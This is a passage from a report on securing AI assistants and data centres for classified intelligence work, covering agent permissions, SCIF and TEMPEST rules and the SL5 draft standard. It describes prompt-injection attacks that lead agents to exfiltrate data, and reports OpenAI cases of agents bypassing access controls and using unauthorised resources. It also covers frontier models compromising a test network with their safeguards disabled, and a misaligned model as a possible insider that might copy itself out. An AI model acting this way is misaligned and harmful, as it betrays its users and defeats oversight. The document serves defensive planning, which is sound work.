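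An answer sometimes needs a higher label than any of the files it draws on, because several Secret facts may together reveal something Top Secret. This is known as compilation in American classification rules. An assistant that gathers scattered facts in seconds makes it more likely, so answers that combine many files deserve closer review.

If a model is trained on classified files, the sources for each answer include the entire training set. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have extracted verbatim passages from several of them. The weights and every answer therefore take the highest classification level and every compartment in the training set. Checking a user's access when the assistant retrieves files doesn't help, because the information is already in the model. If the agency trained its assistant on all three files in the table, only people with a Top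 Secret clearance and access to both ORCHARD and LANTERN could use it. Removing one file later could require retraining the model.

An agency can avoid this by training the model only on material that all its users may see and supplying the rest through retrieval. It could also train a separate version for each group, which costs more but may be worthwhile when a group needs the model to have a specialised skill that it can't learn from retrieved passages.

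### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An intelligence agency is unusually exposed because it collects its adversaries' documents. A foreign service could plant an instruction in a shipping report for AI systems to search for files on informants and copy the names into a link. If the agency intercepts and files the report, the assistant might retrieve it months later to answer an unrelated question.

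Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 as the "confused deputy", in which a program uses its own broad permissions to carry out a request from a user who lacks them. In his example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. A user without that permission gave the compiler the name of the billing file as its output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

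Databases had a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives instructions and documents in one stream of text, with no equally firm separation between them. Training the model to ignore planted instructions and screening incoming files both help, but neither stops every attack.

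An AI agent takes actions, such as searching files or sending messages, as well as writing text. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that one poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for reconnaissance or for moving through a network. In 2025, Aim Security demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files. A single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

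An attacker can steal data this way only if the assistant can access private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant for intelligence files needs the first two, so the agency should remove the third. The assistant should have no web access or email, and the chat window should not load images from links, because a link's address can carry stolen data out.

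The access rule also limits the damage a planted instruction can do. The instruction can't fetch the wartime assessment for the Secret-cleared analyst, because the search service would refuse the request whatever the model had read. It can still make the assistant give a false answer from permitted files, for example that the docks closed last year. Links to the passage behind each claim would let the analyst check the answer, but a busy analyst might not.

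### Limiting what an agent can do

The agency may later want the assistant to draft reports, update a database or message other offices. The simplest way to build such an agent is to run it under the analyst's account, which lets it do everything the analyst can. Valente and Zalewski, two Google security specialists, call this "ambient authority" in a paper discussed below.

Instead, the agency can give the agent its own identity, linked to the person it works for. The logs then show whether the analyst or the agent opened a file, and an administrator can disable the agent without locking out the analyst. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) sets out three principles: agents need well-defined human controllers, carefully limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe.

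The user's rights should be a ceiling on the agent's, and the agent's role and its task should narrow them further:

rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

The symbol ∩ means that a right counts only if it is on all three lists. Suppose the analyst may read 40,000 files and delete 200 drafts, while the agent may read files but never delete them. The task covers 900 files about the port, of which the analyst may read 600. The agent can read those 600 files and delete nothing, so an attacker who plants an instruction could misuse 600 files instead of 40,000. If the agent passes work to a second agent, that agent should get the same rights or fewer.

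The agent proves these rights with a credential issued for the task. The credential might name the agent, the analyst and the port assignment, permit only searching and reading, and expire after 15 minutes. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. A short expiry time reduces this risk because a credential found in a file after it expires no longer works.

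A person should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside the agency, deleting records or lowering a classification label. The approval screen must show the action itself, because a misled agent could describe it falsely. Someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so the list of actions that need approval has to be short.

The agency should log every action the agent takes. Google Cloud recommends this so that investigators can work out what happened and why. The tools and the search service should write the logs, since an agent that controls its own log could leave actions out.

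*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) applies similar ideas to a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. According to Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the design assumes that someone may have manipulated the agent, so safeguards outside the model verify its actions and restrict the code it writes. The same approach suits the analyst's assistant, whose mistakes would be harder to reverse than a refund.

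In 2020 NIST left open how software agents should authenticate themselves. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence returned to the question in February 2026 with a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. In it, NIST proposes a demonstration project to adapt existing identity standards, and asks how to tie an agent's actions to a person and limit the harm from prompt injection. In spring 2026 the NSA, CISA and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on adopting AI agents. They recommend a verified identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and human approval for high-impact actions. The two documents are consistent on the main controls, but the concept paper is only a first step towards a standard, and an agency buying agents from several suppliers may have to connect different identity systems itself.

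### When the agent itself misbehaves

The zero-trust principle "assume breach" means planning as if an attacker were already inside the system. When an agency uses AI agents, its own software may be the inside threat, even with no attacker involved.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents taking actions that their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cases occurred between January and early October, most of them in May or June. In some cases, agents got around access controls or used resources nobody had given them. OpenAI often discovered the behaviour months later. It has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, strengthened its security controls and extended its monitoring.

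The cases can't show how common such behaviour is without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI also tests models under conditions that an agency's assistant might never encounter. Still, the cases show that an agent can overstep with no planted instruction and no intruder. The limits on rights and credentials work with or without an attack, because the search service can block a forbidden file whatever the reason for the request. Given the delays in discovery, an agency should also plan for an agent that misbehaves unnoticed for months, and limit in advance how much it can read or change in that time.

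### The UK network tests

An attacker may also use AI to break in. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

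*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had separate account systems for corporate, management and research computers, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools.

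| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run agency would be, or limit what the result shows:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' safeguards | Users of the public versions would face refusals |
| The network had automated endpoint protection but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents | Defenders might have noticed and stopped a run lasting many hours |
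| Virtualization-based security, including Credential Guard, was off | These Windows features help protect stored credentials |
| The software patches dated from before September 2026 | Later patches might have closed some routes |
| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | They could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers |
| The goal was one administrator's password hash | The test didn't measure whether the models could find and remove files unnoticed |
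| The network was small and on the organisation's own premises, with no cloud identity service, real users or old systems | Most organisations' networks are very different, and old systems can make them easier to attack |

AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Both median costs are below the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest attacker, a hobbyist. A hobbyist can't normally get these models without safeguards, but the comparison suggests that an attacker's budget is becoming a poor measure of their skill. Progress has also been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

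An agency that follows "assume breach" can use the test as a rough estimate of how long a hardened network might hold if nobody is watching, which is less than a day against the faster model. Barriers inside the network are most useful when they give defenders time to notice an intruder, so the agency needs people or automated systems that respond within hours. Because the models were trying to take over an administrator's account, the agency should also run the decision point under separate administration and keep a copy of the labels that the domain's administrators can't edit.

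### Does AI need more than zero trust?

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) argues that zero trust as companies now practise it is reaching its limits. Google's version, BeyondCorp, dates from 2014 and decides whether a person on a certain device may use an application. It assumes that users are human and act at human speed, but agents make requests far faster. One application may also hold both routine and highly sensitive files.

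Beyond Zero makes access decisions for each action on each piece of data, rather than for the application as a whole. Fixed rules set minimum restrictions that always apply. In addition, an AI "reasoning engine" compares the request with the user's job, current assignment and recent behaviour. It can allow the action, refuse it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a manager's approval. If the risk remains high, the system can cut off some or all of the user's access, usually without human review.

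In the main example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a strategic plan. BeyondCorp allows the request because the user, the agent and the machine are all valid. Beyond Zero requires a relevant work assignment for such plans, which this user lacks, so it asks the user to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data.

The access rule for the Secret-cleared analyst checks each file and the purpose of the request, so it would also have stopped SalesGenie, without using AI. NIST's 2020 tenets already call for access to individual resources, with least privilege and attention to behaviour. Valente and Zalewski's criticism therefore applies more to systems that check access only on entry to the application than to zero trust itself. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) likewise describes the model as extending zero trust to AI agents.

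Others apply the existing principles directly. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) sets out a tiered zero-trust architecture for agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar view from the NCSC about security in general, that AI isn't making established practice obsolete but leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics. None of the weaknesses in the attacks the NCSC had seen were new. AISI's test a week later complicates that view, because its models did original research against a network that had the basics in place. But the NCSC was describing attacks that criminals carry out now, often with cheap open models, while AISI measured what the strongest models can do with their safeguards off.

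Beyond Zero's AI layer could help detect misuse that breaks no fixed rule. If the analyst's agent opens all 600 permitted files in a minute to answer a question about one dock, each request is allowed but the pattern is suspicious. A simple limit on the number of files would catch this, but not an agent that slowly collected only the passages on one informant. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* reports that early internal deployments have improved the detection of access abuse. However, the paper gives scenarios rather than measurements, so it is hard to tell how often the engine would miss an attack or interrupt legitimate work.

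A model that judges requests can also go wrong. It may read text that an attacker wrote, so a planted instruction could target the judge as well as the agent. OpenAI's most recent published case involved a model it uses to grade other models. In November 2026 Google released a preview of a related product, in which a judge model can block an agent's action before it runs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). Blocking is the right power to give such a judge, because if it can only add restrictions to the fixed rules, an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what those rules allow. Valente and Zalewski also foresee letting the engine skip challenges when a user seems low-risk, which would help an intruder who imitates that user's habits.

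Government agencies need the AI layer less than Google does, because their classified files already carry labels, while a company may have to use AI to guess which documents are sensitive. The layer would also need a live record of who works on what. In an intelligence agency, that record would show who has access to which compartments and what they are investigating, so it would need at least as much protection as the files.

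## The room: SCIF rules applied to an AI data hall

The code that checks access to classified files runs on a physical server. Many of the hardware makers' security guarantees no longer hold once an attacker can open that server, so an agency also has to control the room. For Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), the most closely guarded US intelligence, the room must be an SCI facility (SCIF). The main SCIF rules are public, but they mostly describe offices and conference rooms and don't fit a hall of AI racks well.

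### Who approves a SCIF

People may process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in an accredited facility, called a SCIF. This basic rule comes from *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive usually called ICD 705, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, sets the general standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the building details.

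The head of an intelligence agency accredits its SCIFs or names one accrediting official to do so. This official approves the design and a construction security plan before building starts, and the official or a deputy inspects the finished room. Only the agency head or a different named official can waive a rule, so nobody can both request a waiver and grant it.

An agency needs a waiver to exceed the rules as well as to fall short of them. If it wants stronger protection for its model weights than the specifications provide, it has to document the risk that justifies the extra measures. Bonham and Brown, who design secure buildings, report in *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* that accrediting officials apply the rules differently from project to project. An agency planning an AI hall should therefore get its official's view before it orders the racks.

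The SCIF rules are changing. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) reports that a January 2025 memorandum gave every SCIF until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. Later that year, the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore described an overhaul in *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) that would require radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors. But according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the real-estate firm Cushman & Wakefield, the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans on 4 May 2026. The firm adds that version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from 2021, still applies and that a revision is coming. Its account is more recent and specific, so version 1.5.1 is the safer baseline. A new hall should probably have shielding anyway, because ODNI warns that adding it after construction costs significantly more.

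### Walls, doors and alarms

The perimeter of a SCIF includes its floor and ceiling. Builders must extend the walls above any false ceiling and below any raised floor, which many data halls have, and must build the perimeter so that a break-in leaves visible damage.

The type of wall depends on how people store SCI when they aren't using it. Closed storage means locking everything in approved safes, while open storage lets it stay out. A hall of running racks would almost certainly count as open storage, since the racks can't go in a safe.

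| | Closed storage | Open storage with an outer layer of security | Open storage without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested wall | Three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound insulation | Same | Same, plus steel mesh or plywood |
| Time for guards to respond to an alarm | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

The outer layer, which officials call security in depth, improves the chance of noticing intruders before they reach the room. A fenced compound with controlled gates can qualify, and so can a military base with its own response force.

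A five-minute guard response may be too slow for an AI hall, because the DDRop attack takes a few minutes at a server. An intruder could fit the device and leave before the guards arrive. After an unexplained alarm, the agency should check inside the servers as well as look for missing equipment.

The alarm has to cover the room whenever no one is inside. To test a motion sensor, someone takes four steps at one step per second, and the alarm must sound in at least three of every four trials. Each alarm zone may have only one false alarm in 30 days. Hot exhaust from the racks could set off sensors that detect body heat, so the agency should test those sensors with the racks at full load.

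A SCIF has one main door, 1¾ inches thick, which closes by itself. If no cleared person is watching the entrance, an automated system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. It may admit at most one impostor in 10,000 and turn away at most one authorised person in 1,000. An empty room also needs an approved combination lock to secure it.

Ordinary SCIF walls must have a sound rating of at least 45, at which a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferences need a rating of 50, at which even brass music is faint or inaudible. These ratings protect against accidental overhearing, not hidden microphones. If the agency forbids classified conversations in the hall, it can avoid much of the soundproofing.

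### Devices, visitors and repairs

Phones and other portable devices fall into three risk groups. A calculator is low risk. A device that can record or transmit is medium risk if someone can physically disable those features, and high risk if making it safe is harder or impossible. Within the United States, a device may enter a SCIF only if it is low risk or the agency has reduced its risk to low. Servers raise the same concern, because some come with a Bluetooth or Wi-Fi unit that lets technicians check them by phone. ODNI bars radio transmitters that nobody has evaluated and approved, so the agency should order servers without those units.

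Staff must log every visitor's name, organisation, citizenship and purpose, and keep the log for two years. A cleared escort stays with uncleared visitors at all times, and a light, sign or similar signal alerts everyone else to their presence.

AI racks would bring many such visitors. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. At that rate, a hall with twenty racks of 72 GPUs would have about 130 interruptions a year, or one every three days. A restart would fix some of them, and newer GPUs running a finished model may fail less often, but the hall would still need regular repairs.

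An escort who doesn't understand the hardware can't tell whether a technician has fitted a genuine memory module or one with a spying device. The specifications require escorts with technical knowledge for telecommunications equipment, and an agency should require them for AI servers too. Better still, it could hire or train its own cleared technicians.

Compartments make repairs harder. Some SCIFs store material from particular compartments in an inner area, and everyone with free access to that area must have approval for all of those compartments. A technician who can open a rack that holds an index covering many compartments might need approval for every one. Visitors without those approvals may enter only when the material is in containers and out of sight, which is hard to arrange with a running rack. The accrediting official would have to decide whether a locked rack with encrypted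 disks is good enough.

Failed parts can't simply go back to the manufacturer. When office equipment such as a copier breaks, staff must erase its temporary memory and remove its disks and permanent memory for destruction. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, but the circuit board also has permanent memory for firmware. If the agency can't remove or reliably clear that memory, it may have to destroy the whole board. The agency should negotiate a warranty that lets it keep failed parts, and it should store spares on site. A 5 percent reserve for 1,440 GPUs is 72 GPUs, enough to fill a rack.

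### How equipment gives data away

A computer's electric currents change with the data it processes, and changing currents produce radio waves. Someone with a suitable antenna can sometimes recover the data. According to a declassified NSA history, engineers from Bell Telephone demonstrated this during the Second World War. They worked in a building some 80 feet from a cipher machine and recovered about three-quarters of the text it was processing. Signals can also leave a room along power cables, pipes and other metal. TEMPEST is the US name for the rules and techniques against such leaks.

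GPUs leak too. In 2022, researchers used a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable to work out the structure of the neural network it was running. They didn't recover the weights, and the sensor had to be very close. A large model's size is also a strong defence. An eavesdropper who could extract 1,000 bits a second without error would need about 250 years to copy a terabyte of weights, but only a quarter of a second to copy a 256-bit encryption key. Keys and short secret answers are therefore much more exposed than the weights, and a stolen key may let a thief decrypt a copy of the weights taken some other way.

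Agencies have four main ways to reduce such leaks:

- Shielding surrounds the equipment with metal, which blocks radio waves.
- Filters on power lines let the slow alternating current through and block the faster signals that carry data.
- Separation keeps equipment that handles readable secrets ("red") away from lines that carry only encrypted or unclassified data ("black"), because a signal can jump from one to the other.
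- Distance weakens the signal before it reaches anyone who might be listening.

Engineers measure the reduction in decibels:

reduction = 10 × log₁₀(power before ÷ power after)

In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so it is 10,000 times (40 decibels) weaker at 100 metres than at 1 metre. Adding a 60-decibel shield would bring the total reduction to 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. The NSA's specification for shielded rooms, NSA 94-106, requires up to 100 decibels from the shield alone, on all six sides. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, notes that the shielded walls in the SCIF specifications fall short of this.

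STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025), a copy of a Pentagon checklist, requires 30 centimetres between red equipment and black wires that leave the inspectable space. The inspectable space is the area around a SCIF where an eavesdropper could not practically operate, or where the agency could find and remove one. For cables without metal conduit, *TEMPEST* lists a gap of 5 centimetres, or 15 if they run side by side for more than 30 metres. A wire from a leak detector inside a crowded rack could easily break the 30-centimetre rule. Optical fibre would be a good replacement because it doesn't conduct electricity.

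The required measures vary by site. A specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures. ODNI's checklist for the review covers the distance to the site's boundary in each direction and any occupied areas within 100 metres. A hall in the middle of a large base might need little shielding, while the same hall next to another company's office might need a full metal enclosure. ICS 705-1 describes the specialist's role as advisory, but according to a briefing from the Society of American Military Engineers, SAME (2024), the specialist makes the final decision on countermeasures.

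### Power, coolant and fibre

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, uses about 130 kilowatts, and the newer Rubin racks use more. Liquid carries away about 115 kilowatts of the Blackwell rack's heat, and air removes the rest. Twenty Blackwell racks would need about 2.6 megawatts, and every service they depend on has to cross the SCIF's perimeter.

A shielded hall drawing 2.6 megawatts at 415 volts, a common supply in large data centres, needs about 3,600 amperes, and every wire carrying that current needs a filter. The specifications also recommend bringing electricity in at a single point, whereas data centres often use two separate routes so that one accident can't cut off both. The agency would have to either persuade its accrediting official to allow the second route or accept the risk of an outage. Filters can't hide slow changes in the load, so someone monitoring the supply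 outside could still tell when the hall was busy.

**Coolant.** The flow of water depends on the heat and on how much the water warms up:

litres per second = kilowatts ÷ (4.2 × temperature rise in °C)

If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees, one rack needs about 2.7 litres a second and twenty racks need 55. At a flow speed of 2 metres a second, that takes a supply pipe and a return pipe, each 19 centimetres wide. A metal pipe can conduct signals out of the room, so the TEMPEST specialist may require grounding or a non-conductive section.

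The hole is a problem as well. Radio waves pass through a wide tube but die out quickly in a narrow one. For a round metal tube full of air, the lowest frequency that can pass is roughly:

frequency in gigahertz = 17.6 ÷ width in centimetres

A 10-gigahertz wave passes easily through a 19-centimetre duct, but in a tube 1 centimetre wide and 4 long it weakens by about 105 decibels. Air vents in shielded rooms therefore often contain a metal honeycomb of narrow tubes. A water-filled tube lets in lower frequencies than an air-filled one but absorbs high frequencies strongly, so engineers have to design and test water pipes separately. Carrying 55 litres of water a second through 1-centimetre tubes, at the same speed as in a single 19-centimetre pipe, would take about 350 tubes and a stronger pump. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes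 a SCIF with narrow passages for air and plumbing, and with filters on the power and building-control lines.

Cooling equipment also needs monitoring, which suppliers often do over the internet. A SCIF's records must list every outside connection to its building systems and the protection on each. Technicians may maintain telecommunications equipment remotely only from a SCIF or an adjacent controlled area, over an encrypted link. The safest arrangement for an AI hall is a control room next door, with no connection to the supplier. The baseboard management controllers, which can restart the servers or rewrite their software, should be reachable only from that room.

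**Fibre.** Glass fibre doesn't conduct electricity and fits through a narrow tube, so it is the easiest of the three to bring through a shield. Protecting the data outside is harder. Cables carrying unencrypted SCI between two SCIFs must run in a protected distribution system, typically a sealed conduit with regular inspections or an alarm. The alternative is to encrypt the data at both ends.

Neither encryptors nor a conduit works well for a model spread across two rooms. Each of the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack can have its own 400-gigabit network connection, for a total of 28.8 terabits a second. One rack would need 288 100-gigabit encryptors at each end of the link. A conduit avoids the encryptors, but every metre of it needs protection and inspection. It is far simpler to keep the racks that run one model in the same room and send only prompts and answers outside.

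### Time, cost and existing projects

Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer. Stolley and colleagues give 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone. Fisher puts the cost at several times that of ordinary office space. These figures are for SCIFs in general, and an AI hall also needs heavy power and cooling. NVIDIA has been releasing a new generation of accelerators roughly every year, so a hall designed around today's rack may open with outdated hardware. An AI hall should have plenty of spare conduits, which the specifications allow if builders fill and cap them.

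No agency appears to have published a full design for a SCIF that houses modern AI racks. The closest public example may be the building for El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for classified nuclear weapons work. The laboratory spent about $100 million to prepare the site, raising its power capacity from 45 to 85 megawatts and nearly tripling its cooling. El Capitan has more than 44,000 liquid-cooled accelerators, so scale and liquid cooling don't rule out classified use. But nuclear weapons data comes under the Energy Department's own rules, so the project doesn't show how an intelligence agency's official would interpret ICD 705.

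A modular hall, built in a factory and shipped in sections, could save time because the factory can work while builders prepare the site. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims to meet SCIF standards without modification may be wrong. The rules also apply wherever the fabrication takes place, so the accrediting official should be involved before the factory starts. For an AI module, the official should most closely inspect the joints where pipes and cables connect, because the shielding becomes much less effective if the site crew adds an unfiltered power line.

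### Is a SCIF the opposite of zero trust?

A SCIF resembles the "M&M" model of network security that Kindervag criticised, because it has a hard perimeter and everyone inside has passed the same checkpoint. An agency that spends heavily on the perimeter may neglect the checks inside it.

The case of Jack Teixeira supports this objection. He was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who held a Top Secret clearance and worked in a SCIF. From 2022 he shared classified material online, first by typing it out and later by photographing documents he had taken home. Walls, locks and alarms could not stop him, because he was allowed to be in the room. His work didn't require him to read intelligence about the war in Ukraine, and a system that checked each file against his assignment could have blocked his access to it.

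A SCIF is still compatible with zero trust as long as entering the room doesn't give anyone the right to read a file or administer a server. Compartment rules already follow this principle, since a person can work in a SCIF for years without access to some of the material inside. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Kashyap likewise treats controlled physical access as necessary but insufficient.

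The room and the digital checks stop different attacks:

| Threat | The room alone | Digital checks alone |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tampers with a server's memory | Usually stops it | Attestation may still pass |
| A radio receiver outside picks up a key | Shielding and distance stop it | No help |
| A thief uses a stolen password over the network | Stops it only if no outside connection exists | Device and location checks can refuse it |
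| A cleared analyst opens unrelated files | No help | The access rule can refuse it |
| An administrator reads prompts from memory | No help | A TEE can prevent it |
| Someone alters a chip before delivery | No help, unless an inspection finds it | Little help |
| A cleared technician can both open and administer a server | Little help | Little help |

The last two threats remain even when an agency has both kinds of protection. The agency can also control its suppliers, separate the technician's two jobs, and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens a rack.

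The room's badge readers and alarms may run on a network, and an intruder who controlled that network could add a badge or silence a sensor. The specifications apply some zero-trust principles to this system. Each administrator needs a separate account, only people with SCI approval may change the settings, and the software must log failed logins. The combination lock also helps because it doesn't depend on the badge system, so an intruder who issued a false badge at night would still find the door locked.

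## The SL5 draft standard for AI data centers

The SL5 draft standard adapts SCIF rules, which mostly cover rooms where people read and talk, to data centers. It aims to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 in March 2026. It has no legal force and is openly incomplete, but it turns RAND's highest security level into requirements that builders, chip buyers and personnel offices could follow.

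### Who wrote it and why it is incomplete

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names the project's leaders as Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. About 100 people contribute to the technical work, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

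The task force wants American AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company can change its password rules in a week, but it can't build a shielded hall, get a security feature designed into a chip or vet a workforce in six months. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures with long lead times and leaves out most ordinary controls. A site could meet every requirement in it and still fall well short of SL5.

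The draft is an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. Control SC-29, for example, calls for diverse technologies in certain components but doesn't specify which ones. The overlay specifies the encryptors between sites, which must come from at least two suppliers. An agency that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. The overlay's web edition lists 43 controls in 10 families.

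The draft standard is designed to defend against an adversary in RAND's top category, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for AI companies whose models can nearly do AI research by themselves, rather than for governments. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed only at that threat, though many of the defences against spies would also hinder such a model.

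### The layout

The whole SL5 network is air-gapped, and every machine and terminal on it sits in a Red Zone, an area built to SCIF standards. The models an organisation decides need SL5 protection, called "covered models", run in Weight Enclaves inside that network.

| Area | What happens there | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Ordinary office work | No network path to protected information |
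| SL5 network, in Red Zones | Research, experiments, work with less sensitive models | No connection to outside networks |
| Weight Enclave, within the SL5 network | Training, running and studying covered models | Only signed code, and a cap on outgoing data |

Inside an enclave, software runs only if people have tested, approved and signed it. The draft forbids interactive coding there. This would heavily burden researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need the weights and usually work by trying something, looking at the result and changing the code. The rules are looser elsewhere on the SL5 network. A covered model can write an experiment inside the enclave and have it run outside, in a confined machine with few privileges, without a full human review of the code.

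The accelerators in an enclave must protect data even from their own host. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before decrypting the data. After the computation, it encrypts the result before restoring access. It also encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators. Because the data is unencrypted during the computation, the chip needs tamper protection around its computing cores and memory, and may erase its secrets if it detects an attack. Current GPUs don't meet all of these requirements. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

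### Links between sites

The SL5 network can extend over several sites, but each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers. Each encryptor must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. The two-encryptor requirement comes from the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products.

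Suppose a spy agency has a secret way into 1 in 20 encryptor models. If the flaws are independent, it can defeat both encryptors on only 1 in 400 links. But products from different manufacturers may share a software library or an algorithm, so one flaw could defeat both. A government agency should therefore ask for different algorithms as well as different manufacturers.

Two devices in series also make an outage more likely, since the link shuts down if either fails. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to provide backups without creating a way around the encryption.

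### Screening incoming data

An air-gapped network still needs documents, code and training data from outside. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, or plant examples in training data that make a model misbehave later. The overlay treats such content as malicious code. Everything a model might read goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors there quarantine anything suspicious, and people review all or a sample of the quarantined items. The organisation keeps examples of the attacks it finds. It also records which detector version checked each item, so that it can recheck old data when the detectors improve.

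A hypothetical agency receives a million documents a day, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 90 percent of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags about 1,009 documents a day, 9 of them hostile, and misses one hostile document. Reviewing the flagged documents at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours a day, or the work of 21 people.

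A 90 percent success rate may also be too optimistic against a state that can first test its attacks on similar detectors. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. The problem is worse for an intelligence agency because it collects its adversaries' documents.

### Staff and the two-person rule

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the model weights. All staff complete a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. Screeners repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From SenL-3 up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the employee leaves.

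Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Two people must also approve any sensitive operation on the weights or their keys, and if the operation is on the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce this approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Requiring two people would stop a single bribed administrator, but not two who work together.

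The entry rules could be hard to apply. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every terminal on the SL5 network is in one. Read literally, the rules would require a SenL-4 researcher to have a weight custodian nearby all day. A company could give SenL-5 to most of its researchers, but that would undermine the purpose of keeping the group of custodians small. A later version of the standard could solve this by setting a lower entry level for Red Zones that contain only terminals.

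### Compared with a SCIF

| Subject | Usual SCIF rule | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cables leaving the secure area | A protected conduit or encryption | Both, for all traffic from a Weight Enclave |
| Entrance | A self-closing door with an identity check | Two interlocking doors with sensors against tailgating |
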